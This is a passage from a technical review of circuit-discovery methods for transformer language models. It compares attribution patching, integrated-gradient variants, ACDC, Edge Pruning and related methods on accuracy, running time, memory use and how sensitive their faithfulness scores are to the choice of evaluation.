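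These savings apply to whole queries and keys. Each edge into a query supplies only part of it, so patching each edge alone produces a different query and different attention weights. An edge version of the repair would have to calculate those weights separately for each edge. EAP-IG needs less compute and is a partial remedy because its path passes through the steep part of the softmax.

The second failure Kramár and colleagues found in ordinary attribution patching comes from **cancellation** within a single prompt. A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later components. Suppose that patching it lowers the score by 1.00 directly and raises it by 0.90 indirectly, for a total effect of −0.10. If the linear estimate overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total becomes −1.00 + 0.99 = −0.01, which is ten times too small.

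The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It adds up the absolute values and divides by the number of layers minus one, because blocking a component's own layer removes its whole effect. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the indirect effect goes through only one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The result is (1.00 + 10 × 0.01)/11, or 0.10.

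The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence. If the linear estimates had been perfect, GradDrop would have given (1.00 + 10 × 0.10)/11, or 0.18, and overstated the effect. GradDrop is meant to keep important components from getting scores near zero. The tradeoff is that some scores are too high, but exact patching can later correct them. GradDrop also needs an extra backward pass for every layer.

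Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation caused the false negatives by dividing each component's direct effect by its total effect. A ratio far above 1, such as the 10 in the example, means that the indirect effect cancels most of the direct one. Among MLP neurons, the three worst false negatives that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, while the median was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The first two ratios are consistent with cancellation between direct and indirect effects. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

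Attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the other fast methods in the study, and AtP* did even better. On one set of attention components in Pythia-12B, most of the improvement came from the attention repair. To estimate what AtP* might have missed, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of unchecked components. If patching many such groups has little effect, a large undiscovered effect is unlikely.

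### What integrated gradients leave unrepaired

Integrated gradients use several gradients instead of one, but the extra gradients come from inputs that never occur in text. When EAP-IG blends "John" with "Charlie", the duplicate-token heads receive a vector that may only partly match the earlier "John". The gradient then measures how the model reacts to a partial repetition, which may have little to do with how it handles a real one.

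If only one activation affects the output, the path between its two values doesn't matter, because the slopes always add up to the same total change. With several activations, the path determines how that total is divided among them. For example, in the AND gate y = ab, suppose a and b both go from 0 to 1. If they move together, each scores 0.5, so the two edges are treated as equally important. If a moves first, it scores 0, because changing a has no effect while b is still 0. When b then moves, it gets the full score of 1.

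EAP-IG has another source of error inside the model that extra steps don't remove. It takes even steps between the input embeddings, but later activations may not change evenly. Suppose an input x goes from 0 (corrupted) to 1 (clean), an activation is z = x², and the output is y = z². Patching z changes y by exactly 1. The slope of y with respect to z is 2z, or 2x², and its average over even steps in x approaches 0.67. Five steps give 0.88, so more steps make the estimate worse here. Some variants interpolate the activation itself, which gives the correct value of 1 with enough steps.

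EAP-IG still scores each edge on its own, which is why its scores for the redundant edges in the earlier toy model were misleading. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* notes that even exact patching has this limit, and that scoring edges independently may be less accurate than a search such as ACDC.

### EAP-GP: a path that adapts to the model

EAP-GP keeps the basic form of the score but changes the path to avoid the flat stretches that Zhang and colleagues found on EAP-IG's straight line. The path starts at the edge's clean activation. Each step moves the activation one unit in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared distance between the model's current output and its output with the corrupted activation. The score is the average task gradient along the path, multiplied by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations.

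The saturation example shows a weakness in this design. At a = 2, small changes in a don't alter the output, so the distance has a slope of 0 and gives no direction to move in. A real model is rarely perfectly flat. Because every step has the same length, even a tiny gradient moves the path out of a nearly flat region, but the direction then depends on that tiny gradient.

EAP-GP's algorithm also doesn't ensure that the path ends at the corrupted activation. If the clean and corrupted activations are 20 units apart, five steps of one unit cover at most a quarter of the distance. The slopes along the path are therefore no longer guaranteed to account for the whole change in the output.

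Zhang and colleagues report a gain of up to 17.7%, which is their best result on any one dataset. The gain on IOI is much smaller and depends on circuit size. At 96.79% sparsity (about 1,040 edges), EAP-GP has a faithfulness of 88.14% and EAP-IG has 85.52%, but EAP-IG is ahead at 98.39% and 98.79% sparsity (about 520 and 390 edges). They also report that EAP-GP matches or beats earlier methods in precision and recall when compared with circuits found by hand.

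Elimadi's pilot study found no advantage for EAP-GP. It compared the two methods on the same two further-trained copies of GPT-2 Small and scored them by the area under the faithfulness curve, with circuit size on a logarithmic scale. A method with perfect faithfulness at every size would score about 10.4.

| Task | Copy of GPT-2 Small | EAP-IG's area | EAP-GP's area | EAP-IG's lead | Lead divided by 10.4 |
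|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Ordinary training | 0.87 | −0.97 | 1.84 | 0.18 |
| IOI | Adversarial training | 0.60 | −0.70 | 1.30 | 0.13 |
| Greater-than | Ordinary training | – | – | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Greater-than | Adversarial training | – | – | 0.56 | 0.05 |

The last column gives EAP-IG's average lead in faithfulness across the range of circuit sizes. The lead is substantial on IOI, but the methods are almost equal on greater-than with ordinary training. Some areas are negative because many small IOI circuits did worse than the model with every edge corrupted.

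Elimadi also repeated the test with a greedy search that keeps circuits connected, to check whether disconnected circuits could explain the result. On IOI, the search added 0.81 to EAP-IG's area and 0.48 to EAP-GP's, so EAP-IG's lead grew. On greater-than, the leads barely changed.

The pilot is weak evidence against the published method. No public code was available, so Elimadi wrote a version that calculates one path at the input and uses it for every edge, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe a path for each edge's own activation. Elimadi did not check this version against the published results and says that a bug could explain its poor performance. Seth and colleagues list EAP-GP among the better-tested methods in their library, which also starts its path at the clean embedding.

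### SCA: rankings without corrupted prompts

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduce spectral circuit analysis (SCA), which uses gradients to rank attention heads and MLP weight matrices instead of edges. SCA is also meant to solve a different problem. Patching methods need carefully matched corrupted prompts and can find different circuits when those prompts change.

SCA starts with 100 examples of a task and five paraphrases of each. It calculates the gradients of the task loss with respect to the model's weights and averages them over each example's paraphrases to reduce the influence of wording. For the attention heads in each layer, it uses singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of the 100 averaged gradients. A head scores highly if it has a large share in those directions and the gradients in its layer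 point the same way across examples. SCA ranks the MLP matrices in the same way.

This doesn't solve saturation. If an activation is on a flat part of the curve in all five paraphrases, the gradient through it is zero each time, and no decomposition can recover its effect. EAP-IG at least samples points outside the flat region.

SCA does no better overall than the EAP methods on IOI. The paper compares each method's ranking of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads with the 26 heads in the hand-found circuit, using average precision, which is the mean of the precision at each rank where a circuit head appears. A random ranking scores about 0.18, SCA 0.694, and the EAP methods between 0.86 and 0.89. The first ten heads in both the SCA and EAP-IG rankings all belong to the circuit, and SCA ranks the name movers higher, at an average position of 2.3 compared with 6.3 for EAP-IG. SCA falls behind between about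 the 15th and 50th positions, where the EAP methods find the induction and duplicate-token heads.

On the greater-than task, the paper patches each method's highest-ranked heads with corrupted values and plots how quickly the model loses the ability to do the task. SCA's curve stays close to those of the EAP methods. On a version that uses prices instead of years, removing four-fifths of the effect requires patching roughly 20 to 40 heads with SCA's ranking, but only about 5 to 15 with the rankings from the EAP-IG methods.

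## Running time and memory as data and models grow

EAP trades accuracy in its scores for speed. The benefit of that speed depends on the number of prompts, the size of the model and the researcher's hardware.

### How many passes each method needs

For each pair of prompts, ACDC needs about one forward pass per edge, while EAP needs two forward passes and one backward pass in total. EAP-IG with five steps needs the corrupted run plus a forward and a backward pass at each blend. Edge Pruning's compute depends instead on the number of training steps. Bhaskar and colleagues train for 3,000 steps on GPT-2 Small, using 32 prompt pairs per step. Each step needs the full model's output on the clean prompts, its activations on the corrupted prompts, a run of the masked model, and a backward pass.

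With 200 prompt pairs and GPT-2 Small, this gives the following totals, where each pass covers a single prompt:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 6.6 million | 0 |
| EAP | 400 | 200 |
| EAP-IG, inputs, five steps | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Edge Pruning | 288,000 | 96,000 |

ACDC's total is an upper limit, because the software can skip the edges into a component that has no outgoing edges left. The version of EAP-IG that blends activations takes more compute than the version in the table. Mueller and colleagues report that its number of passes is proportional to the number of steps times the number of layers, which means about 60 blended runs per prompt in GPT-2 Small and 160 in Llama-3.1 8B.

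ACDC is hard to speed up with more hardware. Each test depends on which edges were removed before it, so ACDC must test the edges one at a time, and extra GPUs can only help by splitting up the prompts within a test. Exact patching of single edges needs as many passes, but its measurements are independent, so they can all run at the same time.

The number of forward passes ACDC needs grows linearly with the number of edges, which grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Syed and colleagues mistakenly write that the number of passes grows exponentially with the number of nodes. If each of n nodes feeds every later one, there are n(n − 1)/2 edges, so 100 nodes have 4,950 edges and 200 nodes have 19,900. Separate query, key and value inputs multiply the number of edges by up to three but don't change how it grows. The number of possible circuits does grow exponentially, since a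 graph with E edges has 2^E subsets of edges. Searching all of them would be infeasible, but ACDC is greedy and tests each edge once.

Haider and colleagues make a different error when they say that ACDC needs on the order of n² forward passes for n edges, although elsewhere they correctly describe the growth in edges as quadratic. Their claim about passes would be true if ACDC measured every remaining edge again before each removal, as they describe. Such a search would take over 500 million passes per prompt on GPT-2 Small.

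### From 200 prompts to 100,000

Bhaskar and colleagues timed three of the methods on the 30-template version of IOI, using one H100 GPU and circuits with a sparsity of 96.6%:

| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Seconds | KL, 400 prompts | Seconds | KL, 100,000 prompts | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 | 0.88 | 40,759 | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 | 3.66 | 43 | 3.78 | 12,260 |
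| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 | 0.22 | 2,931 | 0.20 | 3,042 |

With 200 prompts, EAP takes 21 seconds, Edge Pruning 46 minutes and ACDC more than five hours. ACDC's time slightly more than doubles when the number of prompts doubles. Bhaskar and colleagues did not run ACDC on 100,000 prompts, but at 94 to 102 seconds per prompt it would have taken 109 to 118 days.

Edge Pruning's running time barely changes as the training set grows because the amount of training is fixed at 3,000 steps of 32 prompts, or 96,000 prompts in total. It uses each prompt 480 times when the training set has 200 prompts, and most prompts once when it has 100,000. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that more passes through the data would increase the time proportionally.

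At 100,000 prompts, Edge Pruning is both the fastest and the most faithful method in the table. EAP's time per prompt stays close to 0.1 seconds, so it becomes slower than Edge Pruning at around 25,000 prompts. But there is little reason to run EAP on that many, because its KL divergence rose slightly with more data, from 3.47 to 3.78. EAP's score for an edge is an average over prompts, and going from 200 to 100,000 prompts makes the random error in that average about 22 times smaller. If this error had been the problem, the circuits should have improved. More prompts make the score more precise, but the score itself is misleading. A researcher who wants an EAP circuit for IOI can therefore stop after 21 seconds, though Edge Pruning finds a much better circuit in 46 minutes.

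EAP's long running time at 100,000 prompts may also be due to the software. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports that EAP took 4 seconds on 200 IOI prompts, also on one H100. Its time for Edge Pruning, 2,921 seconds, is close to the one Bhaskar and colleagues report. At 4 seconds per 200 prompts, EAP would take about 2,000 seconds for 100,000 prompts and would be faster than Edge Pruning at every size in the table.

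More data did not help the other two methods much either. Edge Pruning's divergence fell from 0.25 to 0.20, and ACDC's fell from 0.92 to 0.88 but took another six hours of running time. With 30 templates, 200 prompts already include each template about seven times, so the extra prompts mostly add new names and objects. Bhaskar and colleagues expect large datasets to matter more for complex tasks or mixtures of tasks, which is plausible, but this experiment doesn't test it.

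These times are for one circuit of one size, and only EAP can reuse a run for other sizes. Finding the circuits for a faithfulness curve with nine sizes below the full graph, as in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, would take 21 seconds with EAP, about 7 hours with Edge Pruning and 47 hours with ACDC, using 200 prompts. ACDC would probably need more runs to find thresholds that give the right sizes.

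### Memory

Haider and colleagues measured GPU memory use on GPT-2 Small at 72,794 MB for EAP, 33,354 MB for Edge Pruning and 6,270 MB for their own node pruning method. They attribute the difference to the internal activations that the two edge methods keep in memory.

The order of the first two is surprising, because Bhaskar and colleagues list memory as a weakness of Edge Pruning compared with fast methods such as EAP, especially on large models. EAP's formula also requires far less than 73 GB. It uses the change in each component's output and the gradient at each component's input. GPT-2 Small has 157 outputs and 445 separate inputs, each a vector of 768 numbers at every position. For 32 prompts of 64 tokens, storing all of these at four bytes per number takes just under 4 GB, on top of what an ordinary backward pass requires. Haider and colleagues give a batch size of 32 for node pruning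 but none for the other two methods, so EAP may have run on larger batches or with software that stores much more than necessary. Processing a few prompts at a time would easily reduce EAP's memory use and give the same result, since its scores are averages over prompts.

Edge Pruning's memory use is harder to reduce because each component needs its own mixture of earlier outputs. In GPT-2 Small, this means 445 inputs at each position, compared with 25 in the ordinary model. Those 25 are one shared by the heads in each layer, one for each MLP, and one for the final output.

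### CodeLlama-13B and other large models

The largest model in these comparisons is CodeLlama-13B, a code model with 13 billion parameters. It has 40 layers with 40 attention heads each, so its graph has 1,641 nodes that produce outputs, about 10 times as many as GPT-2 Small, and 3.87 million edges, nearly 120 times as many. ACDC would need almost 120 times as many passes as it does on GPT-2 Small, each through a model with over 100 times the parameters. If the time per pass grew in proportion to the parameters, a search with 200 prompts would take seven to eight years on one H100.

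Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on this model instead. The task was to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)", with 3,840 examples for training and 3,070 for testing. They looked for one circuit using a prompt with only an instruction to evaluate the expression, and another using a few-shot prompt with three solved examples before the expression. Each run took 6,000 steps and about 35 hours on 32 H100s.

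The table gives each circuit's accuracy with both kinds of prompt. Agreement is the share of test examples on which the circuit and the full model give the same answer.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, few-shot | Agreement, instruction | Agreement, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Found with instruction prompt | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
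| Found with few-shot prompt | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

On the prompts used to find them, both circuits come within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy with less than 0.04% of its edges. They copy the model less closely than their accuracy suggests. The instruction circuit disagrees with the model on 10% of the examples. If the circuit and the model always answer either "True" or "False", the circuit gets about 6.4% of the examples wrong that the model gets right, and 3.6% right that the model gets wrong. That 3.6% raises the circuit's accuracy, even though the circuit fails to reproduce the model on those examples too.

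Bhaskar and colleagues conclude from the 653 shared edges that the model uses much the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. Two circuits of these sizes would share less than one edge by chance, so some common mechanism is very likely. It is less clear how much of the mechanism differs. The shared edges make up 35% of the edges that appear in either circuit, while two runs on GPT-2 Small on the same task with different random seeds usually had 50% to 70% in common. Separating the effect of the prompt from the effect of the seed would require repeated runs on CodeLlama.

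Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment on CodeLlama shows that Edge Pruning can work on a model of this size, but not that it works better than the alternatives. They report no EAP circuit for CodeLlama, though EAP would have needed far less computation.

Each step of Edge Pruning takes more compute on a larger model. Each run on CodeLlama used about 1,120 GPU-hours, roughly 1,500 times as much as a typical 45-minute run on GPT-2 Small, although the model has only about 110 times the parameters and training took only twice as many steps. Some of the increase probably comes from splitting the model across GPUs and recomputing activations to save memory. The masks also add work, because mixing the inputs takes at least one multiplication per edge for each number in the activation vector. In GPT-2 Small that is 32,491 × 768, or 25 million multiplications per token, about a fifth of the number of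 weights in the model. In CodeLlama it is 3.87 million × 5,120, or 20 billion, which is more than the model's 13 billion weights.

The work grows with the number of edges in all of these methods. EAP takes a dot product for every edge at every position, so it does a similar amount of arithmetic to Edge Pruning. Both perform one vector operation per edge, while ACDC runs the whole model for each edge.

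Mueller and colleagues reached the limits of several methods on much smaller models. Exact patching and EAP with "optimal" replacement values took too long as models grew, and UGS ran out of memory. These three methods have results for GPT-2 Small and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, but not for Gemma-2 or Llama-3.1. EAP without those values and both versions of EAP-IG ran on all four models.

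These limits depend on the available compute as well as the method. Edge Pruning learns a mask over edges, as UGS does, but it ran on a 13-billion-parameter model with 32 GPUs. The number of parameters alone doesn't determine the limits either. By the counting rule used for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 has about 74,000 edges, fewer than half of Qwen-2.5's 180,000, because it has fewer heads per layer. Exact patching should therefore take only about twice as much compute on Gemma-2 as on Qwen-2.5. On Llama-3.1, which has 1.6 million edges and 16 times as many parameters as Qwen-2.5, it should take about 140 times as much compute as on Qwen-2.5.

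In July 2026, Seth and colleagues published newer timings for GPT-2 Small on the IOI task, using 256 prompts to find the circuit and 256 to test it. EAP took 66 seconds, EAP-IG 87 seconds and ACDC 3,322 seconds. ACDC took about 50 times as long as EAP, compared with about 900 times in Bhaskar and colleagues' results. The ratio is smaller partly because the newer timings include evaluation, which adds proportionally more to the faster methods' totals. Seth and colleagues also scored whole components instead of edges.

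On Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, finding a circuit of components took 82 seconds with EAP and 140 seconds with EAP-IG, or 1.7 times as long. EAP-IG with five integration steps would require about four times as much computation as EAP, so much of the time probably goes to work that both methods share, such as preparing the data. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, EAP-IG took four and a half minutes, including evaluation, for a task about refusing harmful requests. Gradient methods are therefore still practical for models of this size. Seth and colleagues compared their full set of methods only on GPT-2 Small, again because of memory limits, since one of the methods, IBCircuit, trains a mask on all its data in a single batch.

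### Shortlists and cheaper passes

ACDC's running time depends on the number of edges it tests, so running it only on EAP's top edges, as Syed and colleagues recommend, should save a lot of time. If EAP kept 5% of GPT-2 Small's edges, ACDC would test about 1,600 edges instead of over 32,000, and the five-hour search on 200 prompts would take about 16 minutes.

In the docstring test, combining EAP with ACDC recovered the circuit better than EAP alone, but running times were not compared. The test varied the EAP and ACDC thresholds independently and plotted each resulting circuit against the ROC curve of EAP alone. This favours the combination somewhat, because two thresholds produce many more candidate circuits than one, and some may beat the EAP curve by luck. Choosing the thresholds on one task and testing them on another would remove this advantage.

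*PAHQ* (2025) keeps ACDC's search but reduces the computing resources each pass needs. It loads 8-bit copies of the attention weights onto the GPU in advance, and a scheduler uploads 32-bit versions for the calculations that need high precision. If every calculation used 8 bits, rounding errors could reverse ACDC's decisions, because ACDC compares small changes in the KL divergence with a threshold, and the errors could be as large as those changes.

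Lower precision can only reduce ACDC's time by a constant factor. If every pass on GPT-2 Small took a quarter of the time, the search on 200 prompts would still take 78 minutes, compared with 46 for Edge Pruning. A model with four times as many edges would cancel the gain. Combining lower precision with a shortlist from EAP would help more, because ACDC would run fewer tests and each would take less time.

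Gu and colleagues applied the shortlist idea to Edge Pruning. Their method, hybrid attribution and pruning (HAP), uses EAP with a very low threshold to discard the least promising edges. It then rescales the EAP scores to between −1 and 1 and uses them to set the starting values of Edge Pruning's masks. A team in the 2025 shared task also started Edge Pruning from gradient scores, but without removing any edges first. The results below are for IOI on GPT-2 Small at about 94% sparsity:

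| Method | Logit difference | KL divergence | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.13 | – | 4 |
| Edge Pruning | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 |
| HAP | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 |

HAP takes 46% less time than Edge Pruning, and the two methods are about equally faithful here. Gu and colleagues describe HAP's circuits as slightly less faithful on both measures, but their KL divergence is 0.002 lower, a difference too small to matter.

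The source of the time saving is less clear. Gu and colleagues say they used the same training settings as Bhaskar and colleagues, which would mean 3,000 steps. A shorter list of edges doesn't reduce the number of steps, and it makes each step faster only if the software skips the discarded edges. If HAP instead stopped training early, it should be compared with ordinary Edge Pruning stopped at the same point, which might also have found a good circuit by then.

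The first stage uses a low threshold so that it keeps heads to which EAP gives low scores, such as the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit. When Gu and colleagues used EAP alone at high sparsity, it lost some of these heads, while HAP kept all four (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). This is a good reason to keep the threshold low, but it doesn't show that HAP improves on Edge Pruning alone, which has no first stage that could discard these heads.

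Gu and colleagues tested only one task on one small model and did not tune the threshold. The potential savings are larger on a model like CodeLlama. A shortlist of 10% of its edges would cut the mixing from 20 billion multiplications per token to 2 billion, if the software skips the discarded edges instead of multiplying them by zero.

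## How far the choice of measure changes the ranking

The earlier comparisons rank the methods by a score, usually some form of faithfulness. Other studies test the score itself, either by measuring one circuit in several ways to see how much the score changes or by checking whether the better circuit gets the better score. A few of their results would change the ranking, while the rest leave it unchanged but make small differences in score harder to trust.

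### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit they found by hand recovers 87% of GPT-2 Small's logit difference. They mean-ablated whole attention heads and treated each position in the prompt separately. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit while varying these choices. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score substantially, to a median well above 100% when they kept positions separate. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with corrupted values instead of means, and when they ignored positions. Some combinations produced scores below 0%. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same combination.

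Even the order of averaging affects the faithfulness score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 5 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 4 and 1.5. Both pairs average 2.75, so dividing one average by the other gives a faithfulness of 100%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 80% and 300%, which average 190%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues divided first, the IOI circuit's score rose substantially, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero.

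The docstring circuit is just as sensitive to how it is measured. The original test patched whole heads with resampled values. Miller and colleagues found that with edge ablation the circuit scored much better with mean values than with resampled ones, so the original test could have given more or less confidence in the same circuit depending on the ablation used. Keeping token positions separate lowered the docstring scores, the opposite of its effect on IOI. The model therefore seems to do some of the computation at positions that the published circuit leaves out.

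Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, so a set of prompts alone doesn't determine the best circuit. Their Tracr example supports this, since one program has two correct circuits. A third task, in which Pythia-2.8B has to name an athlete's sport from three options, shows how much the replacement values can contribute. Accuracy is about 33%, the same as guessing, when the whole model is mean-ablated, but 0% when the replacement values come from an athlete in a different sport, because those values favour a wrong answer.

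Miller and colleagues measured hand-found circuits, so their IOI and docstring results don't show how the discovery methods rank. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives faithfulness scores for both hand-found and automatically discovered circuits under three ablations. Optimal ablation replaces activations with trained values, like those tested in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

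| Task | Circuit | Size | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Hand-found | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| IOI | ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| IOI | EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| IOI | Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| Docstring | Hand-found | 8 heads | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Docstring | ACDC | 129 edges | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |
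| Docstring | ACDC | 52 edges | 0.990 | 0.866 | 0.898 |
| Docstring | EAP-IG | 500 edges | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

The choice of ablation does change the order here. On IOI, Edge Pruning is closest to 1 with resampled values and furthest from it with means. On docstring, the smaller ACDC circuit ranks first with means, the larger one with resampling, and the hand-found circuit with optimal values. Edge Pruning has an advantage with resampling because it trains its masks with corrupted values.

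The table compares circuits of different sizes. For EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, Zhang and colleagues took the smallest circuit they tested that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on validation prompts with resampling. EAP-IG's circuit had about 25 times as many edges as Edge Pruning's. The ACDC and Edge Pruning circuits are closer in size, but their order still reverses between resampling and means.

### Keeping edges or keeping components

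Some researchers test a circuit by keeping all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls this source-level evaluation and compares it with edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected edges. In GPT-2 Small, a source-level test would keep all 409 outgoing edges of a first-layer head even if only one of them was selected.

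One study ran ACDC on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using a copying task in which the model reads a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and should continue with D. Source-level evaluation raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

A source-level test could also change the ranking, because it favours circuits that spread their edges over many components. In Haider and colleagues' re-run, EAP's IOI circuit involved 116 heads and Edge Pruning's only 41. Keeping all the outgoing edges of EAP's heads would restore most of the model, so its circuit might look more faithful than Edge Pruning's. The main comparisons of edge methods in the earlier sections avoid this problem because they tested selected edges. Miller and colleagues recommend edge ablation for any circuit that consists of edges.

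In Bayat Makou and colleagues' one direct comparison between methods, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy in the models with more than 160 million parameters, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size recovered 2–15%. They point out that taking the top-scoring edges can produce disconnected circuits, so the gap may be due more to the selection rule than to EAP-IG's scores. But ACDC also did better in Khadka's tests, which used greedy selection, so disconnected edges probably don't explain all of its lead.

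### Formal tests of the known circuits

Faithfulness scores have no natural pass mark. In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three requirements for an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often. With the tolerance they chose, the circuit may have the higher score on 40% to 60% of prompts.
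- **Independence.** After the circuit is knocked out, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be statistically independent of the full model's score. Any relationship between them means that some of the relevant computation lies outside the circuit.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should change the score more than removing a useless edge would. To find out what a useless edge looks like, they add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of deleting edges from those.

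The tests covered two compiled Tracr circuits and the induction, IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits previously found in trained transformers. The Tracr circuits behaved as ideal circuits should. None of the other four passed all three tests, though the induction circuit passed two and the docstring circuit passed minimality. All four were still far better than random parts of the model.

A circuit passes each test unless the data show a violation, so passing is easier with fewer prompts. The equivalence test also doesn't account for the size of the differences. A circuit whose logit difference is 0.01 too low on every prompt fails, while one that is 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest passes. The docstring result shows that a circuit can be minimal, with no superfluous edges, and still not do the task. In Conmy and colleagues' version, the same circuit scores a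 wrong name above the right one on average.

Shi and colleagues' results weaken the case for ranking methods by how well they recover hand-found circuits. For two of these circuits, removing 20% of the edges made little difference to how well they matched the model. If 20% of the edges in a reference circuit are useless, a method that correctly leaves them out can't get above 80% recall. The study tested no discovery methods, so it doesn't change the order of ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning.

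### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness can be used to choose between two circuits of the same size. They used IOI, greater-than, docstring, an acronym task and ten InterpBench models. For each task, they ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edge subnetwork probing with 30 seeds. Edge subnetwork probing stands in for Edge Pruning, which they did not run. Each seed had its own 100 prompts to find a circuit, and they fixed every circuit at the exact size of the task's reference circuit (963 edges for IOI, 235 for greater-than, 24 for docstring and eight heads for acronyms).

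Each circuit then received two scores. Its faithfulness was the KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts. Its behaviour score, Q, was the share of 100 new prompts on which it gave the same answer as the full model. For greater-than, the circuit only had to name a later year. In both tests, values from other prompts replaced the removed edges, with three different replacements per prompt. "Worse" means a lower Q. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with the lower Q has the lower (better) KL divergence.

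The table covers pairs of circuits from the four natural-language tasks, and the same method found both circuits in each pair. The loss is the average difference in Q between the two circuits of a misranked pair. In the last two columns, means or zeros replace resampling, but only in the faithfulness test.

| Method | Misranked, resampling | Average loss in Q, points | Misranked, means | Misranked, zeros |
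|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 1.96 | 18.8% | 42.9% |

A method whose 30 circuits are almost equally good will have many pairs that are hard to put in order, so these percentages can't be used to rank the methods. On greater-than, KL misranks 23% of the pairs for EAP-IG, whose circuits have an average Q of 99.7%, and 5% for EAP, whose average is 95.8%. Both circuits in each pair also come from the same method, so the percentages don't show how often KL would wrongly rank one method above another.

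Most of the mistakes are small. With 100 prompts and three replacements each, a circuit gives 300 answers on IOI, so one answer changes Q by a third of a point. The median loss with resampling is 0.67 points, or two answers. Many such pairs might swap places on a different set of 100 prompts, in which case the error would come from Q rather than KL. Only 36 of the 5,316 pairs, or 0.7%, are misranked with a loss of five points or more.

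KL and Q can also disagree for a good reason. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Only the second circuit agrees with the model's answer, so it has the higher Q. But the first is clearly the better copy of the model, with a KL divergence of 0.0008 against 1.57 for the second. Calling the circuit with the lower Q worse therefore decides some of these disagreements by definition. In the results for means and zeros, the two tests also use different ablations, so by Miller and colleagues' argument they partly measure different tasks.

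Geng and colleagues also found misranking among circuits that didn't come from a discovery method. They made these circuits by swapping some edges of a reference circuit for edges outside it, then compared them in pairs. With resample ablation, KL misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the four natural-language tasks. With zero ablation, it misranked 53.4% of pairs on greater-than, and the circuit with the better score had a Q 25.5 points lower on average. Other scores did little better on the circuits from the four discovery methods, where KL misranked 18.0% of pairs, the probability difference 17.6% and the logit difference 16.4%.

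Their explanation is that ablation changes the inputs of the remaining components, and some circuits happen to be less disrupted by this. To test it, they took 100 misranked pairs and searched for removed edges where restoring the model's clean values would correct the ranking, trying up to 50 sets of edges per pair. In 96 pairs, the better circuit then had the better KL divergence, on new prompts as well as on those used for the search. This supports the explanation, but with that many attempts, the search might also overturn many close rankings that were correct. The result is hard to interpret without knowing how often that happens.

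The same study also compares the methods at equal size using Q instead of KL. The last column is the average over the ten InterpBench models.

| Circuit | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring | Acronyms | InterpBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 99.0 | 99.7 | 34.0 | 87.7 | 99.0 |
| EAP | 90.5 | 95.8 | 27.9 | 84.3 | 86.7 |
| EAP-IG | 98.1 | 99.7 | 34.5 | 83.0 | 99.9 |
| ACDC | 94.7 | 98.7 | 36.0 | 85.5 | 97.9 |
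| Edge subnetwork probing | 85.6 | 99.8 | 37.2 | 33.1 | 98.2 |

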